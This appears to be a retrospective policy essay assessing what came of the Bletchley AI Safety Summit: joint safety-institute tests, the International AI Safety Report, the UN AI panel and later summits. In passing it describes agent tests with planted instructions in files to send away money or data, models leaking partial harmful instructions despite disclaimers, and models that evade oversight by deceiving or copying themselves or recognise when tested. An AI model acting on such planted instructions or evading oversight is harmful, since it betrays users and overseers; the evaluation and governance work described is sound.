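The safeguards were uneven. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, and models sometimes attached a disclaimer to an answer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The automatic marker disagreed with the human checkers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%). A shortage of training text is unlikely to be the only cause of such errors, since Japanese has plenty.

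### The third test, on AI agents

In July 2025 the network met in Vancouver and published a third exercise, this time on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in detail in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. They say the members cared less about the scores than about learning how to test agents, since so few people had done it before.

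Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of personal information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nothing real could go wrong. The tasks put the agents in three kinds of situation:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse;
- a user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction to send away money or private data, which the agent should ignore;
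- a user makes a harmless but careless request, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password, and the agent should leave the password out or ask.

The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open model passed 23%. In the previous exercise, where models only had to chat, pass rates had reached about 99% in the best categories.

Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, and on some tasks so did failing to work the tools, so the low figures don't mean that the agents were dangerous more than half the time. In English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because a simulated tool behaved oddly. The pass rate therefore mixes caution with competence, and Seah and colleagues conclude that separate rates for each situation would be more useful. They also ran each combination of model and language only once.

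The automatic marking, done by two models, was worse than in February. One model disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were mostly too lenient. When one task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they treated it as an ordinary transfer, though the humans recognised it as a crime. If an agent started on a harmful job and then paused to ask a question, humans tended to fail it for having started, while some of the marking models passed it because it hadn't finished.

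The human markers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some insisted on a pass or a fail where others wrote "not applicable". Translation added more noise, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool itself. The members concluded that they should settle doubtful cases before testing starts, and that people must check translated code.

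### The same hacking tests in three laboratories

Britain led the second part, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two public benchmarks. They started with identical settings, then changed one at a time. If a small change in settings greatly affects the score, two governments could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous it is.

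Most of the changes mattered less than Seah and colleagues had expected. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but didn't affect the other's, perhaps because the second model had other settings that limited the randomness. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on the harder one.

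The number of attempts also mattered. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 45. A laboratory that tries each task once could therefore report a success where another reports a failure, even with the same model and settings. Making five attempts removed much of this uncertainty, and making ten removed little more.

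The testers also tried letting an agent work for longer. Doubling one model's limit on the text it could process barely improved its results, even though it hit the limit in 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. It was apparently repeating itself without making progress. AISI found in 2026 that extra computing power does change what agents can do, so this result probably reflects two open models of 2025 more than agents in general.

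### Who did what

Singapore and Britain led part of all three exercises. In each, the leading institutes also ran the main tests and wrote the tools for analysing them. Adan and colleagues argue that this matters because an institute that only supplies translations or tasks cannot decide what counts as harm or repeat the test when a new model comes out.

Their main example is Kenya. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By the third, they were also writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in Kenya to the tests. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system, and the results were scored by its rules. The models used for marking were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part to raise the problem with Telugu and Hindi.

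Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may contain more about the leaders than about everyone else, and they cannot tell whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, did much the same kind of work as Kenya, so poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Chatham House's condition is *partly borne out*. AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software, and other governments have copied the idea of a state testing institute. Kenya's staff have gained experience. But nine of the network's ten members are rich, and most of the governments that know least about frontier AI are outside it.

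### From joint tests to written guidance

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two weeks earlier, Australia had announced an institute with "safety" in its name.

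Since then the network has mostly produced documents. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members agreed that a test should have a clear purpose, be repeatable by others, and cover different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be, or how much to publish when the details of a test might help somebody misuse a model. Canada's institute later suggested being open about methods but withholding things like working jailbreaks and data on chemical weapons.

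The first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. It is for outside testers, including private firms, who use existing benchmarks with automatic marking. Some of its advice, such as checking a sample of automatic marks against human judgement, matches what the joint tests had found. The guidance also warns that testers who want automatic marking may end up measuring whatever is easy to mark.

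The guidance leaves out a great deal, though:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents;
- tests of how a model is inclined to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

Those are most of the tests relevant to the dangers named in the Bletchley Declaration. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents next. Starting with the simplest kind of test is reasonable, but the members took twenty months from their first meeting to agree on that kind.

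Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, but pairs of institutes have kept working together. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

The expectation that the institutes would cooperate technically is *partly borne out*. They ran three joint tests and learned things about testing methods, especially about languages, that one institute would have found hard to learn alone. But the network has worked mainly on how to test. It has published no joint test of an unreleased model, the kind of test the governments at Bletchley had been talking about. Britain and the United States were also not in "lockstep" in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI.

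### What changed in Washington and London

The American institute began as a small office inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It got its first director in February 2024 and $10 million in funding a month later. The Biden administration asked Congress for more, but Congress cut NIST's budget.

Donald Trump's administration kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit in February 2025. That June, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities. It also had to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could in principle include its partners' governments.

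The next month the United States did not take part in the third joint test, and nobody gave a public reason. The other members still used American software for part of the hacking exercise. American officials had returned by the end of the year, and NIST published the network's list of agreed practices in February 2026.

CAISI lost two heads in 2026, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). Collin Burns held the job for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so any such ban had exceptions. Khanna, who wanted more scrutiny of China, complained that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship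 in Chinese models.

In October 2026 the institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and looking for back doors in foreign models. It must also help to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The center can still cooperate with other institutes on how to test models, but they have reason to ask whether the standards they help write will favor the United States.

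Britain's change was milder because it only narrowed AISI's subject, whereas the American institute also gained a duty to promote its country's industry. In 2023 the British government had promised that AISI would study everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, observers took the new name to mean that it would no longer cover bias and free speech. AISI kept testing models for misaligned behaviour.

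### Would Washington have built one anyway?

The United States would probably have built an institute without Bletchley, though perhaps later and under another name. Biden's executive order had just given the government a great deal of work on AI safety, and NIST was the obvious place to do it. The institute has also survived under a president with no attachment to Bletchley, which suggests that the government has its own uses for a body that tests models.

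The timing and the name, however, suggest that the summit did influence the American institute. Raimondo announced it six days after Sunak announced the British one, and gave it the same name. The director and the money came months later. The administration seems to have wanted something to bring to Bletchley, and without the summit it might have given the work to existing NIST teams. No public record of the decision settles the matter. It is fairly likely that the summit influenced the date and the name, but doubtful that it influenced whether the institute was created.

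### Is Britain's institute the hub?

AISI is arguably the network's strongest member. It led part of every joint test, Inspect is one of two programs that the network's guidance recommends to new testers, and Britain coordinates the group. But Singapore led just as many exercises with far less money, and the guidance is based mostly on a NIST document. The claim that Britain's institute would be the hub is *partly borne out*. AISI is "a global hub", as Sunak put it, but calling Britain "the home of AI safety" overstates its position, because it needs American permission to see the newest models early.

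The reports that Washington had upstaged London described one week's news, so they count as an expectation only if they implied that the American institute would go on to overshadow the British one. If they did, they are also *partly borne out*. Britain's AISI has had more money and steadier leadership than America's CAISI, and has taken a larger part in the network. But the White House could interrupt AISI's early access to American models, and Britain had no comparable way to block CAISI's access.

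## Did the scientific report become a climate-panel equivalent for AI?

On 26 October 2023 Sunak proposed a "truly global expert panel" that would publish a report on the state of AI science. The panel would survey the whole field, whereas AISI and its partner institutes test individual models. The countries and organisations coming to Bletchley would nominate its members. Sunak said the panel should take inspiration from the IPCC, the climate science body.

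The same day, Chatham House suggested that AISI might become the precursor of a body like the IPCC, though it called this only "one possible eventual outcome". The body would be an independent, international group of experts who would advise governments on how fast AI was developing and how large the risks were. Chatham House also mentioned two common criticisms of the IPCC, that it is slow and that its findings are not binding.

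"An IPCC for AI" can loosely mean any group of scientists from many countries who summarise research for governments. Used more strictly, the term also requires the IPCC's unusual procedure, which commits governments to what the scientists have written.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. In each assessment cycle, the governments agree on the outline of the reports, and hundreds of scientists then write the reports after reviewing the published research. Governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. The scientists keep control of the long reports, but each one has a short summary for policymakers, which governments must approve line by line. The authors attend the approval sessions to make sure that no change contradicts the evidence.

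According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), the climate panel's assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute the science when it next negotiates on climate.

### The two bodies compared

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
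|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and its member governments set its programme | The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned it |
| Chair | Governments elect one for each cycle | Yoshua Bengio, whom Britain appointed, has chaired every edition |
| Nominated advisers | Governments nominate authors and send delegates | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate one adviser |
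| Authors | An elected bureau selects them from nominations | More than 30 writers work under the chair |
| Control over the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers have full discretion |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | British government support |
| Secretariat | In Geneva, at the World Meteorological Organization | AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec |
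| Rhythm | A cycle of six to seven years | About one report a year, with shorter updates |

The biggest difference is who controls the text. Bengio wrote in the first editions that it mattered to him that Britain had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The nominated advisers offer technical feedback, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta comment on drafts, but none can veto a sentence. In January 2025 some of the advisers worked in government or industry. The American adviser worked at the Department of Commerce, the British one was chief scientific adviser at the technology department, and the Japanese one came from Sony.

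The report also includes some research that has not been peer reviewed, provided the research meets standards such as discussing objections fairly and being open about the limits of its methods. This carries some risk of error, but waiting for journals would often have meant describing models that developers had already replaced.

In one respect the two bodies are alike, since neither recommends specific policies.

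### Five publications in 21 months

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out in May, in time for the Seoul summit. The advisers came from the EU, the UN and 30 countries, which were the 28 that had agreed the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the report has a section headed "Differing views". Sunak had praised the IPCC for aiming at consensus, but an honest account of AI research in 2024 had to record a good deal of disagreement.

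The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The number of experts had grown to 96, and the OECD had joined the organisations that nominate advisers. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio, who had until recently thought one of these tests was out of reach, added a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the report.

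That experience may help explain why the team published two updates in late 2025. The first, in October, was a short "key update" on capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), with advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management and had 69 authors. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report.

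The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed. The report included four OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

The number of countries backing the report fell to 29 because the United States dropped out, though China stayed. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is not clear whether American officials objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from international projects. The withdrawal had little effect on the science, as many of the writers work at American universities and institutes, but the government with the most influence over the leading developers no longer endorsed the report.

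### How the findings on risk changed

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI systems can find and exploit some weaknesses in software on their own | Criminals and state-linked attackers actively use AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | In tests, one system sometimes wrote better plans than experts with internet access | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices |
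| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities, and experts disagree about the future | The same, with modest progress towards those abilities | Current systems still lack the abilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| Jobs | Many people could lose their jobs, though new ones might make up for this | Much the same | No effect on total employment so far, but signs of lower demand for junior staff in some occupations |

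The findings on hacking and biological weapons changed most. In under two years the experts went from finding little evidence to describing real attacks, as well as precautions that companies had already taken. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The main conclusion on loss of control hardly changed, but the experts became less confident that tests would reveal a problem. By February 2026 models more often recognised that they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

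The editions are not fully comparable, because the second full one covers less. The first, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second, a year later, was limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, with those subjects left to others. This brought the report closer to Bletchley's original subject, which will have disappointed anyone who thought that subject too narrow.

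Even with yearly editions, a minister who read only the February report would have had an outdated picture by August. By then, AISI had reported the jump in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview, and agents running on an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't show that the report was wrong about loss of control, which it defines as a situation with no clear way to regain control.

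### What governments did with it

Ministers have willingly written forewords to the report. In January 2025 Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain wrote in a joint foreword that it "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the Paris summit. Two weeks later Britain refused to sign that summit's final statement. The 2026 edition has separate forewords by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister. Narayan said the New Delhi summit would showcase the report, while Vaishnaw stressed fair access to data and computing power, a higher priority for India than for Britain.

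It is hard to identify a decision at either summit that depended on the report. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that such meetings help countries coordinate informally. That is a reasonable hope, though informal coordination leaves little evidence to assess.

Legislation provides better evidence. Specialists cited by Tanner and colleagues saw traces of the report in Chinese AI law and California's incident rules. The Chinese example shows that officials found the report's categories convenient, but they could have used them without accepting any of its findings. The Californian example is more substantial because those rules govern what companies do. However, both examples rest on remarks by unnamed participants in a private discussion, so they suggest that the report had influence but don't prove it.

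The IPCC has the advantage that its reports feed into regular negotiations between governments under a UN climate treaty. Frontier AI has no equivalent treaty, so even an excellent report on it has no formal negotiation to inform.

### The United Nations sets up its own panel

The UN now has a scientific panel with a stronger formal mandate. UN member states promised to create one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its forty members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and first met in March 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

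Governments argued over how much influence they should have on the panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and so has inside knowledge and possibly some sympathy for their side. According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration, if only loosely, and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The resulting resolution was vague and did not explain how the panel would settle its own rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such matters, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

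Governments agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its forty members work mainly for such companies in the United States. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed 2026) reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Ties like these are hard to avoid because industry pays for so much AI research. They do not show that anyone distorted a finding, but the panel needs clear rules about them if it wants governments to trust its independence.

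The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its main warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

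### Does the UN panel replace the Bletchley report?

For now the scientific report and the UN panel mostly complement each other. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, and it is a detailed, 220-page assessment of frontier risks. The panel covers a much wider field, and more countries can regard it as their own.

The UN panel's work still overlaps a good deal with the Bletchley report, since it also assesses AI's capabilities, its risks to security and ways of managing them. Both groups also reach a similar conclusion, that governments which wait for proof of a danger may wait too long. Bengio leads one project and co-chairs the other, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups. He also campaigned for licensing and an AI treaty in 2023, and critics will reasonably ask how far those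 views shape either text. The Bletchley report has some protection against his influence because its senior advisers range from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI might threaten humanity, to Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such claims.

If money or experts' time runs short, the UN panel is more likely to survive than the scientific report, because all 193 UN members can claim a stake in the panel and it has already planned its next annual report for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

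The summit probably deserves little credit for the UN panel, which came out of the UN's own negotiations, but it may have provided an example. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, advised on the Bletchley report from the start, so senior UN officials knew how such a project worked before their own panel existed.

### Is it an IPCC for AI?

Sunak's proposal for a report by experts is *borne out*, because the panel and the report he promised both exist, and the summit clearly deserves credit for them. The countries nominated the panel, and by February 2026 it had advised on an interim report, two full reports and at least one update. "Truly global" was an exaggeration for a group of about 30 countries, and the nominees advise on the report but are not its main authors.

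The comparison with the IPCC only partly holds. The report matches it in the loose sense, and its speed answers one of the complaints that Chatham House had mentioned. It does not match it in the strict sense, because governments do not have to approve the text. That was probably the right choice for 2024. If 30 governments, including China and the United States, had needed to approve the summary line by line, they might still have been debating o3's abilities long after OpenAI had replaced it. But it also means that governments have committed themselves to very little, and the United States left without having to say which findings it disputed. The UN panel has wider political backing, but governments do not approve its text either, so AI does not yet have an equivalent of the IPCC in the strict sense.

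Chatham House's suggestion about AISI is also *partly borne out*. AISI has supplied staff for an independent, international and expert-led assessment, which is close to what Chatham House described. But AISI has not become a permanent body of that kind, and the existing permanent body belongs to the UN.

Britain has also only partly met the Institute for Government's more demanding condition, that it should by now lead a network and secretariat modelled on the IPCC. By October 2026 it was coordinating the network of testing institutes and sharing the report's secretariat with Mila. These roles give it a leading position, but neither arrangement is modelled on the IPCC.

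### What happens after 2026

Britain commissioned a report at Bletchley, but nobody at the summit founded a permanent organisation to produce it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page now links to a separate website for "updates and future reports", so officials evidently expected the series to continue. By early December 2026, however, there seemed to be no public announcement of a third full edition, or of a new mandate or budget for one.

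Work may be continuing without publicity, but the team was more open at this stage of the previous cycle. In October 2025 Bengio had already said that the next full report would appear before the summit in India, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Whether the Bletchley report will last is therefore *not yet decidable*. Britain could remove much of the doubt by promising money for a fixed number of years, preferably with other governments so that the series would not depend on one country's budget.

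## Did the summit start a lasting process, and did Britain keep its place in it?

The summits have continued, whatever happens to the scientific report that was meant to inform them. One of the British government's five objectives for Bletchley was a "forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. The government was promising both a series of meetings and that frontier AI safety would be their subject. A week after the summit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), ministers described the meetings planned in South Korea and France as "future AI safety summits" and said they would maintain the pace set at Bletchley.

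### What people expected of the series, and of Britain

Before the summit, Chatham House wrote that the summit's other test was whether it created momentum. It thought that a country with AI abilities similar to Britain's agreeing to host the next one "could be a good sign". Another would be a hosting partnership with countries that had no advanced AI of their own, such as those of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

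Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, thought Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit". But in the Blavatnik School of Government essay he argued that it had produced the outlines of a framework and a "functional global policy community". He thought it mattered that this community would meet again, because bureaucracies, including large technology companies, work to deadlines. He also predicted that governments such as those of India, Brazil and Nigeria would be unlikely to fall into line behind what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion, and would want a greater say.

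Expectations of Britain itself were lower. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute questioned what the country had to contribute on AI. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, wrote just after the summit that its results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But Gill thought other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, and that it was "not clear that we can expect to be humoured again". Gill suggested that British influence might already have peaked. Britain seemed unlikely to lead a regime that included both the United States and China, so Gill advised it to aim for an influential role in one instead.

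### Three summits, three purposes

| Summit | Official title | Place of safety in the programme | Support for the main final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The whole subject | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three themes | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 countries and the EU (ministers) |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Part of one of five themes | About 60 countries and organisations, but not the United States or Britain |
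| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | One of seven themes | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

Counting themes is a crude way to measure a summit's priorities, and it gives Seoul in particular too little credit. But the texts clearly changed after Seoul. Those from Paris and New Delhi drew far more support than the first two summits' texts and had much less to do with frontier safety.

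### Seoul kept to the subject

South Korea wanted a broader summit than Bletchley, and gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. Britain co-hosted, and Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024. Ministers met in person the next day. This was more than the short virtual event announced at Bletchley.

The leaders' declaration treated the three themes as goals that support each other. The ministers were more specific about danger and described two kinds of severe risk: a model that gives real help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks and to develop proposals in time for the summit in France.

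The Seoul summit also produced the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the agreement to link the testing institutes, so most of its concrete results were about safety, though safety was nominally a third of the programme.

Velasco and colleagues use Seoul to explain why regular meetings help. The companies promised there to present their safety frameworks in Paris, so the next summit gave them a deadline. Martin had described this mechanism. Velasco and colleagues also say the summits gave safety teams more influence inside the companies. That is plausible, since executives can pay a safety team more attention when a head of government is about to ask what the company has done, but it is hard to check from outside.

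France therefore inherited two pieces of business, the frameworks and the thresholds.

### Paris changed it

The French summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley rather than twelve. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that France and Europe were good places to build AI, and announced €109 billion of investment in French AI projects. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

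A week earlier, Velasco and colleagues had warned that political attention might fade and the summits' focus might drift. They thought France's wider programme was an interesting way to bring in more countries, but feared it would shift the discussion from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies, and draw it into arguments about matters like social media. They recommended keeping the governance of advanced AI at the core of the series, because no other forum had that as its main purpose.

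The final statement instead called for AI that is inclusive, open and sustainable, and dealt with jobs, market concentration and AI's energy use. It mentioned safety and acknowledged the earlier summits, but it set no thresholds for severe risk and did not assign anyone to finish that work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The companies did better than the governments, publishing many of the frameworks promised in Seoul.

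The United States refused to sign and gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech made it fairly plain that the Americans objected to international rules for AI, and to European rules in particular. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill a new industry.

Britain gave nearly the opposite reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

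Britain was right that the Paris declaration contained little about security. It renamed AISI as a security institute later that week, which also fits its explanation for not signing. But a year later Britain and the United States both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was no stronger on national security. That makes it more likely that the American position influenced Britain's decision in Paris, though it does not prove it. Whatever the reason, Britain had declined to sign the main declaration of only the third summit in the series it founded.

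### New Delhi made it a festival

Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at India's 2026 summit and its exhibition, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the event. Bletchley had about 150 guests.

India hosted the summit to attract business and to show off models trained on Indian data and run on Indian computers, because it depends heavily on American and Chinese technology and wants to depend on it less. Automation also threatens its large outsourcing industry. India also wanted to speak for countries that use AI more than they build it. Safe and trusted AI was one of the programme's seven "chakras", alongside others such as human capital, science, inclusion and economic development.

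Chatham House forecast that the summit would "likely fall short of producing any meaningful international governance agreement" because the platform was too crowded and had too many agendas. It called a global treaty "a distant dream". It noted that earlier summits had each made some progress, but thought their non-binding principles were increasingly inadequate given the speed of the technology and the tension between Washington and Beijing.

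The forecast is *borne out*. The declaration offered voluntary principles and several shared collections of tools and examples. On security, it relied largely on voluntary, industry-led measures. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained so little governance.

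Leading developers also promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, but neither is as demanding as the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam argues that commerce has pushed out the summits' original purpose. About 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. Modi held a round table with chief executives, but there was no equivalent for universities. Nadesalingam compares the recent summits to high-end trade fairs and wants academics to put risk and ethics back at the top of the agenda.

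This view is partly right, but it treats Bletchley's agenda as the proper one and any departure from it as decline. An Indian minister whose voters work in call centres has good reason to put jobs and access to AI ahead of thresholds for dangerous models. Martin's forecast that countries like India would demand a greater say is *borne out*. By 2026 they had one, and they used it to discuss subjects other than those on Bletchley's agenda.

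### What is fixed for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Each host so far has chosen a theme to suit itself, so it is hard to tell from these plans whether safety will return as the theme.

Switzerland is a promising host for the next summit. It was one of the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and Chatham House named it, with Singapore and Brazil, among the states good at building consensus. But the New Delhi summit gave Switzerland much less to build on than the Seoul summit gave France. No group of companies has promised to produce a document for the Geneva summit, and the thresholds that ministers meant to discuss in 2025 are no longer on the summits' agenda.

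Velasco and colleagues proposed a way to protect the subject from the host. Their plan has these main parts:

- a first track on the governance of advanced AI, for countries and companies with real capabilities in the field, which would set its own agenda over several years;
- a second track on the public benefits of AI, open to many more countries, whose agenda the host would set;
- a "troika" of the past, present and next hosts to carry business from one summit to another;
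- a small permanent team in the secretariat, with the host supplying the rest;
- a yearly summit with technical meetings in between, partly to check on earlier promises.

This would have dealt with the problem in Paris, where nobody was responsible for checking what had happened to the thresholds. But the first track would reserve the most important discussion for countries that already have advanced AI, which Martin had predicted other governments would not accept. It would also give leading developers a regular place in talks about their own governance, and one of the memo's main co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. A host that has paid for a summit may also not want someone else to set the agenda for its most important half.

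### The meetings lasted longer than the agenda

The expectation of a lasting process is *borne out* as far as the meetings themselves go. Four summits have taken place in under two and a half years, and a fifth has a host. The series has no treaty, budget or permanent staff, so its survival was not guaranteed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British government still counted the series among its main channels for cooperation on AI, alongside the G7 and the United Nations. Bletchley deserves nearly all the credit, because the later summits trace their origins to it and the first two were announced there.

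The expectation that the summit would start a lasting process on frontier AI safety was only *partly borne out*. The Seoul summit took the subject further than Bletchley had, but the Paris and New Delhi summits did not. Ministers had said that Seoul and Paris would both be "AI safety summits", but neither had that title and only Seoul's content matched it. The surviving parts of the agenda moved to smaller bodies, mainly the testing institutes and the team behind the scientific report.

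The summits passed Chatham House's hosting test twice over. South Korea and France are both serious AI powers, and India co-hosted one summit and then hosted another alone. But the test turned out to be misleading. Governments with ambitions in AI agreed to host because a summit would serve those ambitions, so their willingness was little guide to whether they would keep to Britain's subject, safety. A host with no AI industry might have been better for safety.

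Martin's expectation of a "functional global policy community" is also *partly borne out*. Such a community exists among scientists and technical officials, who have kept meeting and publishing. It did not extend to heads of government, who could not agree on a text in Paris and agreed on a weak one in New Delhi. Chatham House concluded in 2026 that progress was more likely to come from such small groups, and that large summits should spread solutions that others had already tested. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 plan, which expected leaders to set the direction.

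### The United Nations opens its own forum

The summits now have a competitor. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution that created its scientific panel. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, and brings companies and civil society into discussions among governments. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in 2027. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and help for countries with little AI of their own, but not military uses.

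The dialogue has some features that the summit series lacks. All 193 UN members are entitled to attend, so no host has to decide whom to invite, and the General Assembly has already decided that the dialogue will meet again. The scientific panel reports to the dialogue, which gives participants a common starting point. But the dialogue is for discussion, not negotiation, and its main product is a summary by the two chairs.

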